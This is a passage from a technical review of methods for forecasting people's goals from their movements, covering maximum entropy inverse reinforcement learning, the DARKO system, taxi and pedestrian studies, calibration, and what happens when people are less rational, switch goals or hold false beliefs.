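The learning step runs a single backward pass in which the trip may end at any known goal. Each goal normally has a value of zero. If the detector is only ρ_g confident that a goal is real, DARKO uses this value instead:

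V(g) = ln ρ_g

This adjustment multiplies the weight of every path that ends at g by ρ_g. Suppose the kitchen and a falsely detected bathroom are side by side, and the best route to each has the same reward. Without the adjustment, the model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. If the detector's confidence is 0.1 for the bathroom and 1 for the kitchen, the bathroom's probability falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent.

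If each goal has its own value function, ln ρ_g cancels out of the goal forecast, just as a bonus for arriving does. To make a doubtful goal less probable in the forecast, the program should also multiply that goal's prior by ρ_g. Otherwise the detector's confidence affects the forecast only indirectly, for example through the learned weights. Rhinehart and Kitani don't describe adjusting the prior.

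The researchers tested the method by adding false goals at random times to the hand-labelled data. The number of false goals ranged from 10 to 90 per cent of the number of real ones, in steps of 10. They drew five random samples at each of the nine levels in each of the five environments, and ran each of the 225 samples once with the confidence values and once without. The confidence values improved the forecasts (p < 10⁻⁷).

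This was an easy test, because the false goals had confidence values of about 0.1. A real detector sometimes assigns high confidence to a false goal, for example when someone stands still in the hallway for a minute. Rhinehart and Kitani report that the method also helped with their real detector, but the synthetic-noise result is stronger evidence.

### The first trip to a new goal

A goal that is not in the set has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, so the system always misforecasts the first trip to each goal. Each environment had at least six goals and about 40 trips, so this affected at least roughly 15 per cent of trips. Rhinehart and Kitani reported the median error for their forecasts of trip length because the errors on first trips to new goals would have dominated the average.

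The simplest remedy is to add an "other" goal with a small prior and a crude model of movement, such as one in which every available move is equally likely. Suppose "other" starts at 5 per cent, and the woman walks down a side corridor away from every known goal. Suppose also that each of these steps has probability 0.16 for someone going to a known goal and 0.5 under the crude model. The probability of "other" is then 62 per cent after three steps and 94 per cent after five.

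This calculation needs the full likelihoods, because the collected reward R(ξ) doesn't cancel when "other" has its own model of movement. The remedy also fails when the new goal is on the way to an old one. If a woman walks to a linen cupboard beside the kitchen door, her path looks just like an efficient path to the kitchen, so it lowers the probability of "other".

The prior for "other" should fall as the system learns. A common choice is α/(n + α), where n is the number of past trips and α is a constant. If α is 2, the chance of a new goal is 20 per cent after eight trips and 5 per cent after 38. This implies six or seven different goals in 40 trips, roughly the number in the recordings.

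Another option is to treat every known state as a possible goal, much as in the taxi study, and compute the values with forward passes. DARKO could then forecast a first stop at a window that the woman had often walked past. However, a long list of goals can make forecasts less accurate. When Anschel and Keren added six irrelevant goals to a simulated world with two real ones, their method's accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent.

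They also tested what happens when the true goal is missing, by making each method choose among three wrong goals in 200 simulated episodes. WoRD uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic trajectories towards a given point. It compares these trajectories with the observed one and applies Bayes' rule.

| Method | Average probability of its top goal | Episodes with at least 90% on a wrong goal |
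|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| Distance and heading | 0.98 | 95% |
| Kalman filter | 1.00 | 100% |

The two filters track the person with a hand-written model of movement. WoRD's confidence was not extreme, but an average confidence of 0.80 in a wrong goal is still far too high. Like DARKO, it cannot indicate that none of the listed goals fits.

### Proposing goals before anyone reaches them

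Much recent work on changing goals assumes that someone supplies the new ones. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) describes a problem where new sets of goals arrive over time. *GRAML* (2025) trains a neural network to place sequences with the same goal close together, so that one example is enough to add a goal. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to adapt quickly to new goals. DARKO can already add a goal after one visit, and these methods do little to help with the first trip to a new goal. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns a separate policy for each goal, still lists unknown goals as a problem for future work.

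To forecast a first trip, a system has to propose the goal itself. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game in which observers guess the word that someone is spelling with stacked blocks. Their program proposes words that complete the letters stacked so far, and gives each proposal g a weight of:

P(g) P(ξ|g) / Q(g)

Q(g) is the probability of proposing g, and dividing by it prevents a word from gaining weight just because the program proposes it often. The likelihood then lowers the weight of proposals that don't fit the actions. If "ink" is already stacked, "pink" is a natural guess, but it becomes improbable when the player puts a T on top of the P.

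In 16 puzzles with 100 participants, the program's guesses overlapped slightly more with people's guesses (0.33 to 0.36) than those of exact Bayesian inference over every possible word did (0.31). The program was about as accurate as exact inference and needed far less computation. However, every possible goal in these puzzles was in a dictionary, and there is no such complete list of the goals people might have in a household.

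A language model can propose goals without such a list. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), one helps a robot guess what someone is cooking from their actions and a stated preference, such as "something sweet". The model adds and drops possible dishes as the person works. The robot divides its uncertainty by the maximum possible for that number of dishes, and asks a question when the result exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty rises after each question and then gradually falls.

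In 967 simulated sessions, the robot's top guess was right 62.5 per cent of the time when it had the full list of 30 recipes, and 57.5 per cent without the list or any questions. When it asked roughly two questions per session, still without the full list, it was right 75 to 79 per cent of the time. Much of the improvement came from asking, which a forecaster that only watches can't do. The simulated cooks also made no mistakes and never changed their minds. In trials with a real robot, processing each step took 12 to 14 seconds, which is too slow for activities that last 21 seconds on average.

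Proposing a goal from video alone is harder than choosing one from a list. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the best model chose the right goal from four options 84 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people. When models had to generate a goal, it was relevant only 55 per cent of the time. The strongest models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

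A language model could also propose goals to DARKO, which would weigh them using its soft values. If the woman picks up a watering can, the model might propose the balcony, and one more backward pass would show whether her route fits that goal. But DARKO can compute values only for states on its map. If she has never been to the balcony, the map contains no route there, and the system would have to guess one from the floor plan or use the "other" goal.

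## How accurate have the forecasts been?

In studies of taxi drivers, pedestrians and people wearing cameras, maximum entropy forecasts have usually beaten the simpler methods they were tested against. But the margins were often small, and those methods are now old. The main studies also don't report whether goals given a probability of 80 per cent were correct about 80 per cent of the time.

### Ways to score a forecast

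*Top-choice accuracy* is the proportion of forecasts in which the most probable goal is the true one. The *mean probability of the true goal* also reflects how confident each forecast was. For goals on a map, researchers can use *distance error*, which is how far the predicted destination is from the real one. *Calibration* is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often the forecasts are correct. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the goals it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

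Two forecasters can have the same accuracy and very different calibration. Suppose each predicts whether the woman is going to the kitchen or the bedroom on 100 trips, and each gives the right room the higher probability on 80 of them. The first forecaster's higher probability is always 0.80, and the second's is always 0.99.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Mean probability of the true room | Mean log-loss |
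|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 80% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Of the two forecasters, only the cautious one is calibrated. An assistant that acts whenever a probability passes 95 per cent would act on every bold forecast, and be wrong one time in five, but would never act on a cautious one.

The mean probability of the true room ranks the two forecasters the wrong way round. If the favourite is right 80 per cent of the time, a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while an overconfident one who gives it 1 scores 0.80. By contrast, log-loss is lowest on average for a forecaster whose probabilities match the true frequencies. The difference matters because Rhinehart and Kitani scored DARKO by the mean probability of the true goal.

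On real data too, accuracy can fall while log-loss improves. Ziebart and colleagues predicted taxi drivers' turns from counts of earlier turns. Dividing the map into four regions lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 85.1 per cent but slightly improved the average log probability, from −0.322 to −0.319.

Testing calibration takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave the most likely goal a probability of 0.8 on each of 40 trips, it could easily be right anywhere from 27 to 37 times. Forecasts from successive steps of the same trip add little evidence, because they all share one outcome.

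### Taxi destinations

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) reports the largest of the founding tests. Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving over three months and withheld 1,881 routes for testing. They gave each program the first part of a route, without indicating how much of the trip remained, and the program predicted a single point as the destination.

One comparison method was the turn-counting Markov model, with each square of a grid as a possible destination. The other was Predestination, which Krumm and Horvitz published in 2006. It also divides the map into squares, and it rates a square as more likely if the route so far is an efficient way to reach it. It measures efficiency by travel time, whereas the maximum entropy model learns what drivers prefer.

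The table gives the distance error in kilometres. "Average" means the program predicted the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations instead of the most probable one.

| Method | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, 40 × 40 grid, average | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
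| Predestination, 80 × 80 grid, average | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, most probable | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, average | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

The maximum entropy model was clearly more accurate than the Markov model throughout the trip, as long as it used the average. It beat Predestination by about a kilometre after 10 per cent of the trip and by nearly a kilometre and a half after 20 per cent. Predestination was ahead by 0.24 kilometres after 60 per cent, and the two were level after 80 per cent. Most of the advantage over the Markov model therefore seems to come from assuming that drivers travel efficiently, as Predestination also does. Learning the drivers' route preferences helped mainly at the start of the trip.

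Ziebart and colleagues gave both systems the same prior, so the comparison is mostly between likelihoods. However, they built their own version of Predestination with a simpler prior than the original, so the original might have done better. They suggest that their model gained from learned preferences, from working with individual roads instead of squares, and from information about traffic and time of day, but they did not test these explanations separately.

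The early figures also depend heavily on averaging. After 10 per cent of the trip, the model's most probable destination was 11.18 kilometres off, the worst result of any method at that point. Averaging the possible destinations cut the error to 6.70 kilometres. For example, suppose a taxi is equally likely to be going to any of three places, evenly spaced around the centre of town and 10 kilometres from it. Guessing one of the three gives an average error of 11.5 kilometres. Guessing the centre gives an error of 10 kilometres, even though it isn't one of the possible destinations.

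With 1,881 routes, the study had enough data to test calibration, but it scored only one point on the map per forecast. A low distance error therefore doesn't show that the model gave the true destination a high probability. The study also didn't compare the model with a forecaster that used only the prior, so we can't tell how much of the early accuracy came from the route.

The choice of trips could have raised or lowered the errors. Ziebart and colleagues discarded trips that were too cyclic, which a model of efficient travel would handle worst. They also had to guess where trips ended from how long the taxi stood still, so they could mistake a long stop at a red light for a drop-off. But taxi drivers go to many more places than most people, and the researchers expected ordinary drivers' destinations to be much easier to predict.

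The first taxi study, also from 2008, included an easier test with only five destinations. Ziebart and colleagues plotted how often the top-ranked destination was correct over the first 40 per cent of the route, on an axis running from 40 to 90 per cent. The plot includes no other method for comparison. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, but the prior alone could do better if some destinations were more popular than others.

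### Pedestrians on video

In 2012, Kitani and colleagues used 92 surveillance videos, 56 from one scene and 36 from another. The people in them were walking to a parked car, leaving one, or crossing the scene. The researchers trained their model on 80 per cent of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this three times with different splits.

The first test measured how well the maximum entropy model predicted each step when given the true start and destination. This tests the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. The average log-loss per step was 1.594, compared with 1.935 for a model that used only the features of neighbouring patches of ground and 2.197 for a random walk. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the actual step of about 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. A single step is still hard to predict, but a small advantage at each step adds up over a walk.

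Kitani and colleagues then withheld the destination, so the program had to infer it from the tracker's reports. They scored the forecast by drawing sample paths from it and measuring how far these were from the path the person took, rather than by the probability it gave the true destination. For most types of activity, this distance was close to its minimum once the program had received about 30 per cent of the observations. They conclude that a third of a walk is enough to forecast someone's likely path to their destination.

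That conclusion is about paths and is weaker evidence about goals, because if two cars are parked side by side, a path to the wrong one can be very close to a path to the right one. The levelling-off also shows only that later observations added little, not that the remaining error was small.

The same study offers some evidence that the learned weights work in new places. In the second scene, weights learned from the first scene gave an average path forecast error of 7.49 pixels, compared with 8.98 for the second scene's own weights. The first scene had more training data, which may explain this. In the first scene, using the second scene's weights instead of its own raised the error from 9.85 to 10.44. The results are encouraging but come from only two scenes.

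In the 2009 pedestrian study, Ziebart and colleagues reported that forecasts helped a robot balance travelling quickly against staying out of people's way. A rough forecast of where people will walk can help a robot even if it often gets their destination wrong.

### DARKO in homes, offices and a laboratory

In each of the five environments that Rhinehart and Kitani used, the wearer recorded three or four long sequences, each meant to represent a full day. DARKO forecast the goal at every step, and its score is the mean probability it assigned to the true type of place.

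DARKO was compared with logistic regression, the recurrent neural network, a uniform forecast and an event detector. The uniform forecast gives every known goal the same probability, and the event detector uses the most recent states to recognise events before they finish. All four used DARKO's tracking and goal detection, and the three trained methods were retrained after every trip. Each cell of the table gives the score with automatic detection of goals and objects, followed by the score with hand-made labels.

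| Method | Home 1 | Home 2 | Office 1 | Office 2 | Lab 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARKO | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.88 | 0.49 / 0.76 |
| Event detector | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.30 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.40 / 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.66 | 0.35 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.62 |
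| Recurrent network | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
| Uniform | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

DARKO had the highest score in every environment with both kinds of input. An average of 0.49 includes the start of each trip, when the path may fit several goals equally well, so it doesn't mean that DARKO was right half the time.

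Better detection helped more than a better forecasting method. Hand-made labels raised DARKO's average by 0.27, while with automatic detection DARKO led the next-best method by 0.09. Logistic regression with hand-made labels did better than DARKO with automatic detection. When both used hand-made labels, logistic regression's improvement over the uniform forecast was more than three quarters as large as DARKO's, even though it has no model of how people move. Logistic regression uses only the current state, so that state evidently contained much of the information about the goal.

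In Office 2, DARKO led the best rival by only about 0.01 with either kind of input. With roughly 40 trips per environment and no margins of error, that lead could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 0.20 in Home 1 with hand-made labels is more convincing. The measure adds some doubt, because a method could also score higher just by being more confident. Rhinehart and Kitani did not report log-loss for the goal forecasts or test their calibration.

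In plots of the forecast over time, DARKO usually stayed uncertain early in a trip and became more confident in the true goal as the person approached it. The other trained methods gave the true goal a lower probability at most points along the way. Close to the goal, DARKO's confidence was always higher than theirs and varied less between trips. A good forecaster should behave this way, but an average curve can hide individual trips on which the program was confidently wrong.

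DARKO can also forecast how many steps remain, but its advantage was less consistent on this task. Its median error was 6 per cent of the true length in Lab 1 and 17 to 18 per cent in the offices, where a simpler method, finding the most similar earlier trip, had errors of 35 to 43 per cent. In the two homes, DARKO's errors were 30 and 35 per cent, and the simpler method's were about one percentage point lower in both.

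The scripts and the small number of possible places, six to eight per environment, probably made the goals easier to forecast than in everyday life. The competing methods were also weak by current standards. The recurrent network was trained from scratch on a few dozen trips, so we can infer little about today's neural networks from its poor results. We also don't know how well a person would have done with the same video, a comparison that Rhinehart and Kitani left for future work.

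### Training on goals instead of paths

Researchers later tested the method on hand movements. *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell, 2012) used it to predict which item on a screen someone was moving the cursor towards. *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) applied it to depth-camera recordings of household activities such as making cereal. The state was the hand's position, velocity and acceleration, and the program had to infer the hand's target and the type of movement, such as reaching or pouring.

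Monfort and colleagues tested their model on 63 movements. When given the true start and end of each movement, the model identified its type correctly 81 per cent of the time after a fifth of the movement and 90 per cent after four fifths. When it had to find the boundaries itself, accuracy fell to 67 and 78 per cent. As with DARKO, much of the difficulty was in dividing continuous behaviour into separate episodes. Monfort and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty as calibrated from the observed movements, but they report only log-loss and classification scores.

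*Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions* (Gaurav and Ziebart, 2019) identified a weakness in the standard training method. Standard training chooses weights that make the recorded movements probable, but a goal forecast depends on how much more probable those movements are under one goal than under another. Suppose one set of weights gives a movement a likelihood of 0.020 under the true goal and 0.015 under a false one, while a second set gives 0.010 and 0.001. Standard training selects the first set for its higher likelihood under the true goal. But with equal priors, the true goal's posterior probability is 0.57 with the first set and 0.91 with the second.

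Gaurav and Ziebart therefore trained the weights to maximise the posterior of the true goal. The slope they followed is:

∇ log P(g|ξ) = ∇ log P(ξ|g) − Σ_g′ P(g′|ξ) ∇ log P(ξ|g′)

The first term makes the movement more probable under the true goal, as standard training does. The second makes it less probable under all the goals, in proportion to their current posteriors. A change in the weights that would affect the likelihood equally under every goal can't improve the goal forecast, and training doesn't make it because the two terms cancel. But the search can now get stuck on a worse solution, though in the experiments three different starting points led to very similar weights.

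They tested this on recordings of 18 people steering a robot's arm towards one of several hanging balls. The table gives top-choice accuracy.

| Method | 20% of movement seen | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ball | 21.4% | 28.6% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Standard training | 28.6% | 28.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Training on goals | 28.6% | 35.7% | 92.8% | 100% |

Standard training did only slightly better than picking the nearest ball, and the new training did far better after three fifths of the movement. But nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so the results may come from as few as 14 of the dataset's 1,080 movements. In that case, the new training raised the number of correct forecasts from 9 to 13. The gain on the household recordings was smaller but still useful. There, the new training raised accuracy from 84 to 90 per cent after three fifths of the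 movement, and from 90 to 100 per cent after four fifths.

Both hand-movement studies also gave a higher prior to targets closer to the hand's *current* position. This prior already uses the movement as evidence, so the likelihood partly counts the same progress again. This double counting can improve the top choice while making the probabilities too extreme. The accuracy figures therefore reflect the prior as well as the maximum entropy likelihood. When Monfort and colleagues ran their model with a flat prior, its log-loss was worse than with the distance prior.

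### Recent tests on people

New tests of this goal likelihood on real people appear rare, and most recent work uses only part of the method. Mitra, Patil and colleagues (2024) come close, using inverse reinforcement learning to learn a person's preferences and combining hand movement with gaze to predict what the person intended while handing objects over with a robot. They report 99.9 per cent accuracy after 60 per cent of the task. Gaze may account for much of this, since people tend to look at what they are about to reach for.

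Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one set of costs could explain how different people reach for things in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Letting the costs change during the movement reduced the error in the reconstructed paths by an average of 27 per cent. A single set of costs for everyone also predicted the paths accurately, which supports using the same weights for different people. The test did not involve guessing the target.

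Other researchers keep the maximum entropy model but use a neural network instead of calculating the goal posterior. *GoIRL* (2025) predicts trajectories and uses networks to infer where a path might end, because the set of goals is unknown. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* starts from the same application of Bayes' rule, but trains a network to approximate the posterior because the partition function is hard to estimate. Good results from such systems would not show that the original formula forecasts people's goals well.

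## What happens when people do not behave as the model assumes?

The forecasts rest on an exact assumption about how people choose routes. For someone heading to g, the probability of a complete path is:

P(path|g) = exp(β R(path)) / Z_g(s_0)

Here β is the *rationality coefficient*, which multiplies every reward, including those inside Z_g. The earlier formulas set β to 1. A path with one more unit of reward is exp(β) times as probable, so a path's probability falls exponentially as its reward falls. The model assumes that errors are unsystematic, so two paths with equal reward are equally probable whatever mistakes they involve. It also assumes that the person knows the world as the model describes it, including which doors are open, and considers the whole route from the first step.

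Real people break all of these conditions at times, but some failures damage a goal forecast much more than others.

### The wrong rationality coefficient

In the mug example, taking the mug raised the log-odds of the kitchen by 3. With β in the formula, the shift is 3β:

| β | Chance that someone going to the bedroom takes the mug | Odds of the kitchen | Probability of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
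| 2 | 0.002 | 403 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.3 | 0.57 |

Suppose the woman is on the phone and picks things up absent-mindedly, so that 0.3 describes her better than 1. A system that assumes 1 gives the kitchen a 95 per cent probability, but it is wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of the 5 per cent that its forecast implies.

Learning can't separate β from the reward weights, since doubling one and halving the other leaves behaviour the same. The learned weights therefore include a typical β for the training trips, which is wrong for people who are more or less careful than usual. This hardly matters for inferring preferences, since a wrong β still gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It does matter for forecasting goals, because the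 scale of the rewards determines how much the evidence counts relative to the prior. If only one trip in ten went to the kitchen, taking the mug would make the kitchen the most likely goal at β = 1, with a probability of 0.69, but not at β = 0.3, where its probability would be 0.21.

The log-odds are proportional to β only in simple cases like this one. In the one-way junction example, stepping to J gives the kitchen a probability of 0.955 at β = 1 and 0.78 at β = 0.3. At β = 0 the probability is still 0.67, because every route to the kitchen passes through J but only one of the two routes to the bedroom does. Lowering β can also make the path sums grow without limit. With three moves available everywhere and a cost of 2 per move, the sums converge at β = 1, but they diverge at β = 0.5 because the scaled cost falls to 1, which is below log 3 ≈ 1.10.

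Many studies of human behaviour avoid that problem by using *Boltzmann rationality*, the action-by-action model from the taxi study with β multiplying the value of each action's best route. This model has label bias, but it works for any β.

### Inferring β from recent behaviour

A system can also estimate β while the person walks. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep a probability for each of about ten values of β and update them after every action:

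b_new(β) ∝ P(a|s,g,β) b_old(β)

One approach is to treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person, called model confidence. The probabilities are smoothed slightly between updates so that old observations count for less. With several possible goals, the same rule applies to each combination of goal and β.

Suppose β is either 1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and that on each of the woman's first four steps the better move is worth 2 more than the alternative, whichever room she wants. She takes the worse move 12 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 35 per cent of the time if β is 0.3. If she takes the worse move on two of the four steps, the probability that β is 0.3 rises from 0.5 to 0.83. When she then picks up the mug, the probability that she wants the kitchen is 0.74 instead of 0.95.

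Those four steps contained no evidence about her goal, yet they changed the forecast. With the maximum entropy policy, the log-likelihood is now:

log P(ξ|g,β) = β R(ξ) + V_{g,β}(s_t) − V_{g,β}(s_0)

The collected reward R(ξ) cancels when goals are compared, but not when values of β are compared. The model would therefore assign a low β to someone who paces up and down, and their next step would change the forecast less.

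Fisac and colleagues tested the idea with 48 recorded walks by 16 people. They replayed each walk while a simulated drone flew to its own destination, and compared inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the version with inferred β kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, it arrived several seconds sooner than the others while keeping a similar distance from the people. The study evaluated how safely the drone flew and did not score the goal forecasts.

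A low β shows that the model fits the person's behavior badly, but it doesn't identify the cause. A spill, an unlisted destination and a phone call can all lower β in the same way, and each makes the forecast flatter.

### When the goal changes

Suppose the bedroom and the kitchen are at opposite ends of a long hallway, and each step towards a room is three times as probable for someone going there as for someone going to the other room. The woman takes six steps towards the bedroom, remembers the kettle, and turns back. After four steps towards the kitchen, she is still two steps nearer the bedroom than when she started. The formula's odds depend on her starting point and her present state, so they are 9 to 1 in favour of the bedroom.

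If the program knew when she changed her mind, it could take the soft values at that moment as the starting values. Usually it doesn't know, and the standard repair is a *hidden Markov model* over goals, in which the goal itself may change between steps. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, a 2025 work on people collaborating with robots, gives the person a probability κ of keeping the same goal and divides the rest equally among the other goals. Applied at every step to m goals, the rule is:

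P_new(g) ∝ π_g(a|s) [κ P_old(g) + (1 − κ)(1 − P_old(g)) / (m − 1)]

The table shows the probability of the kitchen in the hallway example, starting from equal priors.

| Moment | Goal never changes | κ = 0.99 | κ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 steps towards the bedroom | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| After 2 steps back | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| After 4 steps back | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| After 6 steps back | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

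The repair weakens old evidence even when the person's goal has not changed. Suppose the kitchen's probability rises to 0.95 when the woman picks up a mug, and she then walks ten steps along a stretch that leads to both rooms. The probability decays to 0.66 with κ at 0.95, and to 0.87 with κ at 0.99. A sliding window, as in *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026), discards old evidence more abruptly. In our formula, we would replace V_g(s_0) with the value from a fixed number of steps ago, and picking up the mug would stop affecting the forecast once it fell outside the window.

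It may be better to detect when a person switches goals. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) infers which target a mobile robot's operator has in mind. A neural network estimates from the motion so far whether the operator switched targets within the last half-second, and between switches the program keeps accumulating evidence as usual. The detector uses no information about the possible targets, so it can detect a switch even when the new target is unknown.

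How much this matters depends on how often people change course. *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction* (2016) reports that people in its surveillance videos did so about once each on average. The paper describes this as relatively seldom, but that is often enough to cause problems for a model that allows no changes. It treats a sequence of goals, such as buying a drink and then sitting on a bench, as a separate case, because the person reaches the first goal before heading for the second.

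Other recent systems combine the two repairs. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) tracks goals and β together as hidden states, using the example of a grocery shopper. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) also lets the goal switch at any time while estimating a second parameter of the person's intention. The extra flexibility makes a hesitant step harder to interpret, because it could mean a new goal, a lower β or nothing. *Human Intention Estimation based on Hidden Markov Model Motion Validation* (2018) tracked warehouse workers and included an "unknown goal" state, but it did not work well with more than five goals. The workers' movements fitted too many of them, so the unknown goal stayed the most probable throughout.

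### When the person is mistaken about the world

Suppose the woman leaves her office for either coffee or the library. The library and the nearest café are to the east, and a second café is to the west. The nearest café is closed today, and the system has this information. She walks east.

If the model assumes that she knows about the closure too, she should go west when she wants coffee. Suppose people take the direction that suits their goal 95 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of her trips are for coffee. Walking east then lowers the probability that she wants coffee from 0.70 to 0.11. But if there is an 80 per cent chance that she hasn't heard about the closure, the probability that she goes east when she wants coffee is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and walking east lowers the probability that she wants coffee only to 0.65.

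The difference grows when she reaches the café, reads the sign and turns round. The model that assumes she knew treats this as a detour back to the start, so its forecast returns to the prior of 0.70. The model that allows for a mistake gives coffee a probability of 0.97, because someone going to the library had no reason to turn back.

The general method infers goals and beliefs together. In the notation of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), b is what the person believes about the world, and the policy is:

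P(a|b,g) ∝ exp(−β Q̂_g(b,a))

Q̂_g(b,a) is the estimated cost of reaching goal g by a plan that begins with action a, assuming the world matches the person's belief b. The observer multiplies the action probabilities along the trajectory, updating b whenever the person could have seen something new, to get a joint posterior over goals and beliefs. Summing this posterior over beliefs gives the goal forecast.

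*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested how people infer what someone wants and believes from how he moves. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A list of possible goals that included only the two trucks present would have left out the one he wanted.

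Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates of the student's desires had a correlation of 0.91 with the average judgements of 16 participants, and its estimates of his beliefs had a correlation of 0.78. A version that assumed he always knew where the trucks were, and so could not have false beliefs, matched the participants less well on both desires (0.72) and beliefs (−0.02). The student was an animated triangle with no real desires, so the experiment shows that the model's inferences resemble those of human observers, but not that it can forecast real people's goals. Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios that no rational student could have produced.

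The method is harder to use in a home, partly because the forecast depends on how likely the person is to be mistaken, and the system may have little evidence about that. If there were only a 20 per cent chance that the woman hadn't heard about the café, the probability of coffee after she walked east would be 0.36 instead of 0.65. The number of possible beliefs also grows quickly with the number of objects. Nine objects that could each be in any of seven places allow about 40 million arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reduces this problem by keeping separate probabilities for each object's location, which takes only 63 numbers in this case.

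### When the person plans only part of the way

People also make mistakes because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Boltzmann rationality describes such mistakes poorly because it treats each action as a separate chance to err. Suppose someone takes a five-step detour after overlooking a locked door. If the wrong move has a probability of 0.1 at each step, the model gives the whole detour a probability of one in 100,000. But if the person made one bad plan and then followed it, the probability is closer to one in ten.

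*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people's mistakes as a result of limited planning. The simulated person searches for a route but stops after examining a random number of states. The search picks promising states more often, with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and γ here is the amount of noise. The person then follows the partial plan and makes a new one when it runs out or something unexpected happens. To infer the goal, the program keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and reweights them as the person acts.

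One test world is a maze in which each key opens one door and then disappears, so a short-sighted player can waste a key and never reach the gem they wanted. In a pilot study, eight people watched ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and guessed the goal as they went. The planning model's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a model that assumes Boltzmann rationality. In one case the player turned back for a second key, but the Boltzmann model still gave the wrong gem a higher probability because, under its assumptions, undoing a previous move is a fairly ordinary error.

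The accuracy figures are less one-sided. The table shows how often each model's top-ranked goal was correct in four simulated worlds, after a quarter and after three quarters of the trajectory. The Boltzmann model had an unfair advantage because it was given in advance the states that would come up, so it could concentrate its computation on them.

| World | Planning model, ¼ | Boltzmann, ¼ | Planning model, ¾ | Boltzmann, ¾ |
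|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Network intrusion | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

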